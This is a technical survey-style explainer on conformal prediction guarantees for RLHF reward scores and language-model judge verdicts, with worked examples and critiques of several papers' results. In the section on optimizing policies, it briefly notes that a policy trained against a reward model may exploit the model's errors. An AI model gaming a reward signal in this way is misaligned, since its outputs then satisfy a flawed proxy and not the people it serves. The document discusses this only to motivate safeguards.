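# Conformal prediction guarantees for reward scores and preference judgments under distribution shift

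## Reward models, human judgments and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into an interval, or a set of labels, that contains the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance. It requires no assumptions about the form of the data distribution or the quality of the model, though the intervals are wide when the model is bad. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s, and it is now a common way to attach error bounds to machine-learning systems that nobody can analyze directly.

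A reward model is trained on human judgments to score responses to prompts. Developers of language models use the score as a stand-in for human opinion in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a language model to write responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one stage of current post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities such as style, which no program can check. Because the score only approximates human judgment of these qualities, developers who train against it have good reason to ask how far it can be from what a person would have said.

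### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators in RLHF mostly compare responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it and gives a pairwise judgment, a verdict on which of the two is better. The usual way to turn such verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each response has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the logarithms of the strengths, this becomes

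P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A gap of 1 between the scores therefore corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, and a Bradley–Terry score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

Engineers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then train the model to minimize the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the annotators' verdicts. The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training adjusts the model most on pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. Lambert reports that engineers most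 often make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

The Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation of human preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce that pattern. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution of the responses that the annotators compared. Two teams with the same annotators and unlimited data could therefore end up with different reward models just because different language models wrote the responses.

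### Optimizing a policy against the score

In this field, a policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model before anyone trains it or filters its responses to raise the reward score, and the optimized policy is the result.

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-N. The reference policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model's weights stay the same, but the responses users receive follow a different distribution, so best-of-N counts as an optimized policy. According to Lambert, the premium tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling. Successful implementations of rejection sampling have generated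 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. If the score is the only objective, the policy may come to exploit errors in the reward model, a risk that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for adding a penalty. The standard objective is

average reward − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ reference policy).

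KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the optimized policy's distribution is from the reference policy's. For each prompt x, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses y sampled from the optimized policy, where π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the optimized and reference policies give to y. Developers can compute both probabilities token by token, so they can estimate the penalty from sampled responses. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

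This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by an exponential of its score. Take two responses that the reference policy writes equally often, with scores one point apart. At β = 0.5 the optimum favors the higher-scoring one by about 7 to 1. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws the natural warning from this: errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted can grow large once a policy is optimized against it. The usual defense of the penalty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, is that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. That is a reason to expect smaller errors, but it puts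 no number on them.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction does supply a number, under a condition on how the data arise. The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It needs a calibration set of held-out examples with human labels, used only to set the width of the intervals. It also needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate label fits the model's prediction. For numerical labels, the simplest score is the residual, the absolute difference between the label and the prediction. The procedure takes n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α.

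1. Fix the predictive model, using data outside the calibration set.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of each calibration example with its true label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank k = ceil((n+1)(1−α)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose nonconformity score is at most q. With residuals, this is the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

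Suppose raters have graded 99 responses on a scale from 0 to 10, and a team has used other data to fit a function that converts reward scores into predicted grades on the same scale. With α = 0.1, the rank is ceil(100 × 0.9) = 90, so the interval extends above and below the predicted grade by the 90th smallest of the 99 absolute residuals. If that residual is 1.4 and the predicted grade for a new response is 6.2, the interval runs from 4.8 to 7.6.

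The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new example doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, as when a team shuffles its graded responses and sets some aside. Optimizing the policy after calibration breaks exchangeability because the new responses come from a different distribution.

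Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the label, and it can be proved by counting ranks. If the new response's true grade were known, its residual could be ranked with the 99 calibration residuals. Under exchangeability, and assuming no ties, the new residual is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The interval contains the true grade exactly when the new residual is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration residual, which happens exactly when the new residual is among the 90 smallest of the 100. The coverage is therefore 90/100.

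For general n, the same count gives coverage of k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is rounded up, and exceeds 1−α by no more than 1/(n+1). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that ties between scores can only increase coverage. The rank uses n+1 because the new example is also in the list. This also sets a minimum sample size, which is nine calibration examples when α = 0.1. With only eight, the rank would still be 9, which is more than the number of calibration scores, so the method has to return every possible label.

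The coverage argument does not require the reward model to be accurate or the residual to be a sensible measure of misfit. Accuracy and the choice of measure affect only how useful the interval is. A plain residual gives every response an interval of the same width. Dividing the residual by an estimate of how noisy the grades are for that kind of response lets the width vary. For a categorical label, the nonconformity score can be the negative of the model's probability for that label, and the output is a set of labels.

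The reward model should not be fitted to the calibration examples, because its residuals on them would then be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a less obvious version of this mistake as an exercise. A team with two finished models picks the one with the lower error on the calibration set, then reuses that set to compute the interval. The guarantee no longer applies, because the choice favored whichever model happened to do well on those particular examples. Anyone choosing among reward-model checkpoints should use separate data.

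### Three claims about coverage

"The interval has 90% coverage" can mean several things, and only the weakest follows from the rank argument. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) classified these meanings by what one holds fixed when computing the probability.

In **marginal coverage**, the 90% is a probability over the draw of the calibration set, the new prompt and response, and the rater's grade. It describes the procedure. If many teams each collected 99 grades, built an interval and tested it on one new response, about 90% of them would find the new grade inside their interval.

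In practice, a team collects one calibration set and applies the same q to thousands of responses, so its long-run coverage depends on which calibration set it drew. For independent examples with continuous scores, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, where n is the number of calibration examples and q is the k-th smallest calibration residual. This is because the fraction of the population with a smaller residual than a given calibration example is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the interval's coverage is the k-th smallest of the n fractions.

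In the example, true coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets lead to true coverage below 90%, and about 6% lead to coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a team gets a calibration set that leads to low coverage. More labels reduce the spread, but slowly. With 999 residuals, the standard deviation is still just under 1 percentage point.

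A team can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a wider interval. Using the 95th smallest of the 99 residuals instead of the 90th gives true coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets. Vovk also gives a quick formula for a team that keeps the original rank. With probability at least 1−δ, the true miss rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 99 and δ = 0.05, this gives a crude bound of 22%, while the exact calculation from the Beta distribution gives about 15%. Both calculations require independent examples, because exchangeability alone doesn't support any statement about a particular calibration set.

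Checking coverage on fresh labels adds noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the share of labels covered in a finite test set follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the underlying Beta distribution. With 99 calibration residuals and 100 test labels, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 4 points. A team that measures 84% coverage on such a test has weak evidence of a problem.

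Marginal coverage of 90% is an average over prompts and responses. It does not guarantee that the interval has a 90% chance of containing the grade for each individual input, although people tend to read it that way. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. Similarly, a reward model's intervals could always contain the grade for casual conversation and usually miss it for medical questions, yet still have 90% coverage on average.

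Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage at every input unless its intervals are too wide to be useful. Vovk proved a version of this result, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof for the case where no single input has positive probability. Suppose a method has 90% coverage at every input under every distribution. For any input x and any label y, however implausible, we can alter the distribution so that each draw returns the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise comes from the original distribution. The label at x is then always y, so the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But n calibration examples contain the added pair with probability at most nε, so for small enough ε the calibration data almost always look the same with or without the alteration.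 The method must therefore include y at least 90% of the time under the original distribution too. This holds for every label y, so when labels are on an unbounded scale, the interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. The result applies even when the true distribution is smooth and well behaved, because the method must guarantee coverage under every distribution.

The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts and responses, because text is discrete, but it applies in substance. If a particular prompt and response turn up once in a million draws, 99 calibration examples will almost never include them. By the same reasoning, any method with guaranteed 90% coverage for that pair must include each possible grade in its prediction set at least 89.99% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 10, such a set is hardly more informative than the full range.

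Weakening the guarantee slightly does not help much. Barber and colleagues considered 1 − α coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the subgroups in advance. They proved that no method does essentially better than running an ordinary marginal method at the much stricter miss rate αδ. For example, 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10% of the population requires intervals with 99.5% coverage overall.

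If a team names the groups beforehand, it can get a guarantee for each one. For example, it can sort its calibration examples by task type and compute a separate q for each type, and the rank argument then applies within each type. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among several partial ways around the impossibility, along with coverage conditional on the label. This takes more data. Split evenly over ten task types, 99 graded responses leave about ten per type, one more than the minimum for a finite interval at α = 0.1. With so few examples, the largest residual in each group sets the interval's width. Within each task type, coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

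## What an interval around a reward score guarantees

A conformal interval contains a label at a chosen rate, so its guarantee depends on what the label is. Nobody observes the true reward of a response, so every method for reward models has to define its label using the judgments and grades that annotators supply.

### Recorded ratings and latent rewards

Bradley–Terry depends only on score gaps, and annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores therefore leaves the training loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts, so the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant also has no effect on the optimal policy under the KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by the normalizer Z(x).

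The interval may be meant to cover either a recorded rating, such as the grade a rater gives the response, or a latent reward, a quantity that a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry assumes to explain the verdicts. A guarantee for recorded ratings requires only exchangeability, and a team can check it by collecting more ratings. Nobody can check coverage of a latent reward on real data, because no dataset contains it.

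The undetermined constant still affects intervals for recorded ratings. A team that converts reward scores into predicted grades usually applies one conversion to all prompts. If the scores run high on coding prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, the predicted grades there will be too high and the residuals will be large. Coverage still holds, but the intervals get wider. The interval covers the grade the rater gave, which reflects any habit the rater has of favoring long answers.

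### Conformalized quantile regression

Raters disagree more about some responses than others. Conformalized quantile regression, which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2019, lets the width of the interval vary with this disagreement. For α = 0.1, it starts by fitting two functions that estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the grade given the input. The training loss for the 95th percentile is 0.95 for each point the prediction falls below the grade and 0.05 for each point it lies above. About 5% of grades lie above the predictions that minimize this loss.

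The fitted percentiles can be wrong, so the conformal step corrects them. If lo(x) and hi(x) are the two fitted values, the nonconformity score of a grade y is

max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)).

Each calibration score is the distance by which the grade falls outside the fitted range, lo(x) to hi(x), and it is negative when the grade falls inside. The procedure sorts these scores, takes the one at the usual rank as Q, and returns the interval from lo(x) − Q to hi(x) + Q. If Q is negative, the fitted ranges were too wide and the interval shrinks.

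With 99 graded responses again, if the 90th smallest score is 0.3, a new response with fitted percentiles of 6.1 and 7.0 gets the interval from 5.8 to 7.3. Another with percentiles of 3.0 and 8.0 gets 2.7 to 8.3. The marginal coverage guarantee is the same as before. The varying widths may bring coverage closer to 90% for each kind of response, but no theorem guarantees this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also builds its reward model from quantiles and uses the interval widths to reweight training.

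Human graders usually choose from a fixed set of ratings, but the endpoints of these intervals can fall between ratings. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a boundary adjustment that moves each endpoint to a possible rating. On a scale of whole numbers, the interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, and moving its endpoints to the nearest ratings gives 2 to 4. Moving an endpoint inward to the nearest rating removes no ratings from the interval, and moving it outward adds one, so coverage can't fall. It may end up well above the target when the ratings are far apart.

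### Measured widths for language-model judges

Sheng and colleagues tested these methods on language-model judges, which are language models prompted to grade a response. The conformal step works the same way for a trained reward model, because it needs only numerical outputs from the model. The researchers used three judges (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation) and recorded the log-probability that each gave to each grade from 1 to 5. They then used regression methods to turn each judge's five numbers into an interval for the human grade. The main dataset was SummEval, 1,600 machine-written summaries that three people each graded for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. The label was the average of the three grades. The researchers split the data at random into a calibration half and a test half, repeated this 30 times, and aimed for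 90% coverage.

On SummEval, the better methods came close to the target. One of them, R2CCP, divides the scale into bins, trains a small network to predict the probability of each bin, and keeps the ratings with high enough predicted density. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its intervals covered 89% to 91% of the labels on all four criteria. Their average width was 0.69 points for consistency and 2.62 for coherence, on a scale 4 points long. Conformalized quantile regression covered 91% to 94% with wider intervals. Boundary adjustment raised R2CCP's coverage to between 91% and 93% and left the widths almost unchanged.

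Results were worse on four sets of about 200 graded reasoning answers each. Quantile regression with GPT-4o mini covered at least 95% of the scores, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide, which is most of the scale. CHR, a histogram-based method, produced narrower intervals that covered only 69% to 79%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples led to poor calibration. That can't be the whole explanation, because with random splits the guarantee of 90% average coverage holds at any sample size, and chance would move an average over 30 splits by about one percentage point.

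A more likely cause is that some methods used the same examples to fit the regression and to set the threshold, which makes the calibration residuals too small. The design has only a calibration half and a test half, with no separate data for fitting. The researchers also found that R2CCP's coverage rose toward 90% as the calibration set grew, as one would expect if overfitting were the problem.

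#### The midpoint as a score

Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's grade with the midpoint of the interval. For fluency with GPT-4o mini, this cut the mean squared error against human grades from 3.91 to 0.44. The improvement comes mostly from correcting the judge's severity. GPT-4o mini's fluency grades were off by 2 points on average, and a regression trained on several hundred human grades can learn to correct that. The order of the summaries changed much less. The rank correlation with human fluency grades was 0.33 for the midpoint and 0.32 for the average of the five grades weighted by the judge's probabilities. For relevance, the weighted average ordered the summaries slightly better than the midpoint did. Since best-of-N depends only on the order of the responses to a prompt, using midpoints would improve it little.

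#### Several judges at once

If judges make different mistakes, combining them might narrow the intervals. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) computes an interval for each of the same three judges, then takes separate weighted averages of the lower and upper ends. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so a second calibration step on fresh labels widens or narrows it, using the same nonconformity score as quantile regression. With fixed weights and exchangeable data, the final interval has 90% marginal coverage.

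In the experiments, the combined interval is no narrower than the three judges' intervals are on average. With R2CCP, the combined interval for consistency is 0.66 wide and covers 90.7%. The judges' separate intervals are 0.69, 0.69 and 0.61 wide, and their average width and coverage are the same as the combined interval's. The other results also track the judges' averages, including some that contradict the theorem. On one reasoning dataset, the combined CHR interval covers 74%, about the average of the three judges. The second calibration step should have raised this to 90%, even with the 20 or so labels available for it. The theorem is sound, but the reported figures don't look like the output of the procedure it describes.

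### Set size as a sign of reliability

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, test whether a wide prediction set indicates that a particular grade is unreliable, using 240 of the SummEval summaries and four judges. Each judge gave a whole number from 1 to 5, the label was the average human grade rounded to a whole number, and the nonconformity score was the plain residual. The prediction set contains every grade within the threshold of the judge's grade, so it has between one and five members. Across all judges and criteria, the correlation between set size and the judge's actual error was 0.58. They recommend trusting a grade when the set has at most two members and considering human annotation when it has all five.

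The correlation mostly reflects differences between criteria. Judges made larger errors and got larger sets on fluency than on relevance. Within a single criterion, where a user would need the warning, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34.

This happens because each judge and criterion has one threshold, so in any one split the set size depends only on the judge's grade. If the threshold is 1, a grade of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4}, and a grade of 5 gives {4, 5} because the scale ends there. A set of two therefore means only that the judge gave the top or bottom grade. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to produce wide sets for the same documents, which they read as evidence that some documents are hard to grade. This pattern could equally come from judges giving similar grades.

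Their sets for GPT-4o mini look very different from the intervals that Sheng and colleagues computed for the same judge on the same dataset.

| Criterion | Sheng and colleagues: quantile regression, width in points (maximum 4) | Sheng and colleagues: R2CCP, width in points (maximum 4) | Gupta and Kumar: number of grades in the set (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.15 | 0.69 | 4.76 |
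| Coherence | 2.87 | 2.62 | 4.51 |
| Fluency | 1.44 | 0.92 | 4.99 |
| Relevance | 2.09 | 1.97 | 3.17 |

The fluency intervals are much wider in the last column than in the others. The samples and prompts differ, but the main reason is probably the regression step. GPT-4o mini grades fluency far more harshly than people do, so a set centered on its raw grade has to be wide enough to reach the human one. A fitted regression first removes that constant error. It also captures the fact that nearly all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, so a short interval near the top of the scale contains the human grade most of the time, whatever grade the judge gives. Interval width therefore depends on the prediction rule and the spread of human grades as well as the quality of the judge, and a judge that can hardly tell the responses apart may still produce a narrow interval.

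### Whether 90% intervals can rank two responses

RLHF uses rewards to prefer one response to another. One possible rule is to call A better than B when A's interval lies entirely above B's, but wide intervals can make this impossible. On a scale from 1 to 5, two intervals that are each more than 2 points wide always overlap, because their combined width exceeds the scale's 4 points. In the SummEval experiments, the average width for coherence was above 2 for every judge and every regression method. The intervals for fluency were short, but the differences between summaries were also small.

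*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with judges that grade answers about images. Its main benchmark has 5,717 answers, each with a whole-number grade from one annotator. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that ordered answers best, reached a correlation of 0.46 with the human grades. Its 90% intervals were 2.85 points wide, or 3.41 after boundary adjustment. For another judge, LLaVA-Critic, conformalized quantile regression with boundary adjustment returned the whole scale for every answer, so the intervals always contained the human grade but gave no information about it.

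Scores can still rank two responses when their intervals overlap. Suppose that grades are independent and normally distributed around their predicted values, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A 90% interval is then 2.6 points wide. If one response has a predicted grade 1 point higher than another, their intervals overlap heavily, yet the first response gets the higher grade 81% of the time. The intervals don't separate until the predictions differ by 2.6 points, when the ranking would be right 99% of the time. Requiring separate intervals is therefore much stricter than most uses of a ranking need.

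Ranking two responses when their intervals don't overlap comes with no guarantee that the ranking is usually right. If each interval misses its grade 10% of the time, both contain their grades at least 80% of the time, so non-overlapping intervals give the wrong ranking in at most 20% of all pairs. But if only 15% of pairs have non-overlapping intervals, this bound allows every one of those rankings to be wrong. That is unlikely for a reasonable reward model, but marginal coverage doesn't exclude it. Computing the intervals separately also leaves out whatever the responses have in common, such as a prompt that raters tend to grade harshly. A guarantee about rankings requires calibrating on pairs.

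### From verdicts to a set of latent rewards

The second kind of target needs a different construction because the calibration set contains no latent rewards from which to compute residuals. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairwise judgments and works backward to the rewards. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward of response y to prompt x. For the optimal policy, this equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt.

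The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a pilot policy by DPO on one part of the labeled comparisons.
2. For each comparison in a separate calibration set, use −log of the probability that the pilot gives to the annotator's verdict as the nonconformity score. Compute the threshold at a small miss rate γ.
3. For a new pair, form the set of verdicts that pass the threshold. It may contain "A is better", "B is better", both or neither.
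4. Keep every reward vector under which a verdict would fall in that set with probability at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the miss rate wanted for the rewards. If the set of verdicts is empty, keep all reward vectors.

The reward vector lists the rewards of the candidate responses, shifted to add up to zero because rewards are determined only up to an additive constant. For a pair, only the gap between the two rewards matters. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.04, the values that the researchers used for human comparisons, γ/α is about 0.13. If the prediction set contains only "A is better", the method keeps every gap that gives A at least an 87% chance of winning, which means a gap of 1.87 or more in A's favor. If the set contains both verdicts, the method keeps every gap. The result for a pair is always a half-line or the whole line, so it never puts an upper limit on how much better a response is.

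The Plackett–Luce model replaces Bradley–Terry when several responses are ranked. It fills the ranking from the top down, drawing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its strength. The method keeps the reward vectors under which the rankings in the conformal set have a total probability of at least 1 − γ/α.

#### What Theorem 1 states

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues bounds the probability that the true reward vector lies outside the set by

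α × (1 + Δ/γ), or 1 if that is smaller.

Δ is the preference model's error, the average absolute difference between the true probability that A wins a pair and the probability the model computes from the true rewards. If the model is exactly right, Δ is zero and the set contains the true rewards with probability at least 1 − α. Like ordinary conformal coverage, this probability is an average over calibration sets and new pairs.

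The proof assumes that the preference model is correct. By exchangeability, verdicts fall outside their conformal sets at most a fraction γ of the time. The chance of this varies between pairs, but its average is at most γ, so it can exceed γ/α for at most a fraction α of pairs. The method excludes the true reward only for those pairs. This last step uses the preference model to convert the true reward into the chance of each verdict, so it fails if the conversion is wrong.

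The bound weakens quickly as model error grows. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.04, an average model error of 2 percentage points raises the permitted miss rate from 30% to 45%. An error of about 9 points raises it to 100%, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60% to 40%, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. Its error is 10 points on every pair, which is above that 9-point threshold.

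Only the first half of the method is distribution-free. The set of verdicts has its coverage however people form preferences, but coverage for the set of rewards also requires the preference model to be right or nearly right. For a single pair, one could avoid this assumption by defining the latent gap as the log-odds that A beats B, which always reproduces that pair's probability. But Bradley–Terry must hold across pairs for the gap to be a difference between two rewards that stay the same when either response is compared with a different one.

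Cycles in recorded verdicts (A over B, B over C, C over A) are weak evidence on whether the Bradley–Terry model holds, because nearly equal responses produce some cycles by chance even when the model is exactly right. In the study by Gupta and Kumar, language-model judges compared summaries in pairs, and between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. However, cycles made up only 1% to 4% of all triples, while coin flips would produce 25%. A proper test of the model would require enough repeated verdicts on the same pairs to estimate the probability that each response wins.

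#### How informative the reward sets are

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model by assigning artificial rewards to real responses, so they knew the correct values. They set α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. When the rankings followed Plackett–Luce exactly, the reward sets contained the assigned rewards 97.5% of the time, far above the guaranteed 70%. Coverage was still 98% after they swapped two neighboring responses in 10% of the rankings, so the method tolerates a little random noise. They did not test preference cycles or groups of raters with opposite tastes, which would be harder for the model to fit.

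Coverage this far above the guarantee suggests that the sets are large, and on real data they are. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human comparisons, the trained policy picked the preferred response 60% of the time. At a nominal 90% coverage, its conformal sets contained an average of 1.66 of the two verdicts, so at least 66% of pairs got a set with both, which is compatible with every possible gap. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and a better one would produce more single-verdict sets.

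For a policy with 8 billion parameters, tested on rankings of six responses, the sets at 90% coverage contained on average about 437 of the 720 possible rankings. All the rankings in a set agreed on the order of at least one pair of responses for 0.15% of prompts with γ = 0.01 and for 28% with γ = 0.28.

These sets are meant for cautious training. LatentCP-DPO trains the policy against the least favorable reward vector in each set, which discourages large reward gaps that the data don't support. A set can be useful for training even when it is too large to help a user judge how good a response is.

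### When raters disagree

Better models narrow intervals only up to a point, because part of the width comes from disagreement among raters. Suppose half of all raters would give a response 2 out of 5 and the other half 4. Even a model that predicted this split exactly would need an interval from 2 to 4 to contain the next rater's grade 90% of the time, since an interval containing only one of these grades would be right half the time. Marginal coverage is an average over responses, so a method can miss on a few such responses and make up for it elsewhere, but it can't miss on many if most responses divide the raters this way.

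The width of a 90% interval depends on how many raters' grades are averaged to produce each label. If each rater is equally likely to give a response a 2 or a 4, the average of three raters can be 2, 2.67, 3.33 or 4. Leaving out either end reduces coverage to 87.5%, so the interval must run from 2 to 4. With 30 raters, an interval from about 2.7 to 3.3 is enough. This narrower interval has 90% coverage for the average, but it contains no grade that any of these raters would give. A statement of 90% coverage should therefore say how many people graded each response.

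A comparison by Sheng and colleagues shows how much human raters disagree in practice. They replaced the language model's grade with the grade of one of the three human raters, picked at random, and used it to predict the average of all three. This makes the prediction easier, because the chosen grade is a third of the average. Even so, the intervals on SummEval were 2 points wide for coherence and relevance, which is half the scale. They were 1.33 points wide for fluency and 0.67 for consistency.

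R2CCP does worse than this human baseline on coherence, where its intervals were between 2.17 and 2.65 points wide depending on the judge, although the researchers conclude that it matches or beats the baseline. Where it does beat the baseline, as on fluency, it benefits from a regression fitted to hundreds of human grades, while the baseline uses one rater's unadjusted grade. The comparison gives a sense of how much the raters differ, but it isn't a lower limit on interval width.

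With the same judge and conformal method, Kumar and colleagues report intervals 4.5 times narrower on an image-captioning benchmark with several annotators per caption than on their main benchmark, which has one annotator per answer. Some of the difference must come from averaging out disagreement between annotators. But captioning is also a single, well-defined task, while the main benchmark mixes 14 kinds of task, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

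Latent rewards treat disagreement differently. Under Bradley–Terry, a pair that splits raters evenly has a reward gap of exactly zero, which is as definite as any other gap. The conformal construction can't convey this, because the set of verdicts for such a pair should contain both, and the method then keeps every possible gap, just as it would for a pair on which the pilot policy had no information. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean that all raters are indifferent or that they form two camps with strong, opposite preferences.

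Neither kind of interval shows whether it is wide because the model has learned too little or because raters disagree. More training data would help only in the first case. To distinguish the two causes, a team has to collect several ratings of the same responses and measure how much they differ.

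## What can be guaranteed about a pairwise judgment

When each calibration example is a pair of responses, the label is the human verdict, A or B, and a guarantee can concern that verdict directly. The judge may be a reward model that picks the higher-scoring response or a language model prompted to compare the two. If the judge is allowed to abstain, its acceptance rate is the share of pairs on which it gives a verdict, and its accepted-error rate is the share of those verdicts that differ from the human one.

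A guarantee of "at most 10% error" can refer to three quantities. The first is the probability that a set of verdicts leaves out the human choice. The second is the accepted-error rate of the threshold a team uses. The third is that rate averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

### A set that contains the human verdict

A conformal set for a pair may contain both verdicts, and such a set always includes the correct one. A method can therefore guarantee 90% coverage while rarely choosing between the two responses. For example, a method that returned both verdicts on 90% of pairs and only the wrong verdict on the rest would have 90% coverage.

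Suppose a judge agrees with the human on 75% of pairs, and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% whether it is right or wrong. If the conformal set includes every verdict to which the judge assigns a probability of at least 20%, it contains a single verdict whenever the judge's confidence is above 80%. This happens on 40% of pairs, and a quarter of those verdicts are wrong, so the set misses the human's verdict on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of pairs. Coverage is therefore 90%, and giving single verdicts on more than 40% of pairs would push it below that level. The single verdicts are right 75% of the time, the same as the judge's verdicts before calibration.

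If a share s of pairs gets a single verdict, 90% coverage allows up to 10%/s of those verdicts to be wrong. In the HelpSteer2 experiment by Liu and colleagues, if coverage was exactly 90% and no set was empty, about a third of pairs got a single verdict, and about 30% of those verdicts were wrong.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) object to prediction sets in *LEC* because users can't easily act on a set that includes unreliable answers. In a pairwise judgment, a set containing both responses amounts to abstaining. Someone who plans to use the remaining verdicts, for example as training labels, needs a bound on the error rate among them.

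### Trust or Escalate: a bound for the threshold in use

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives such a bound for language-model judges that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. The user picks a permitted error rate α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold keeps the true error rate among accepted judgments at or below α.

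The method tests each candidate threshold with a binomial upper bound on the judge's error rate. If the threshold accepts k calibration pairs and the judge is wrong on X of them, the bound is the largest true error rate at which the probability of X or fewer errors is at least δ. With δ = 0.1, 5 errors in 100 accepted pairs give an upper bound of 9.1%, so the threshold passes at α = 10%, but it would fail with 6 errors. Even if the judge makes no errors, the threshold needs at least 22 accepted pairs to pass.

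Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the method uses fixed-sequence testing. It starts at a strict threshold, moves to looser ones in an order fixed beforehand, and stops at the first failure. It can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the sequence. The published proof skips this argument and applies a bound for one fixed threshold directly to the selected one, but the theorem for a single judge holds if the team fixes the sequence in advance. The theorem also needs independent calibration pairs, since the error count must be binomial.

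#### Confidence from simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but a poor one leads to a low acceptance rate. Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident when they measured confidence as the probability a judge gave its preferred verdict. Their alternative, simulated annotators, prompts the judge several times, usually five, each time with a few examples of one human annotator's past choices. It then averages the probabilities for each verdict and uses the highest average as the confidence.

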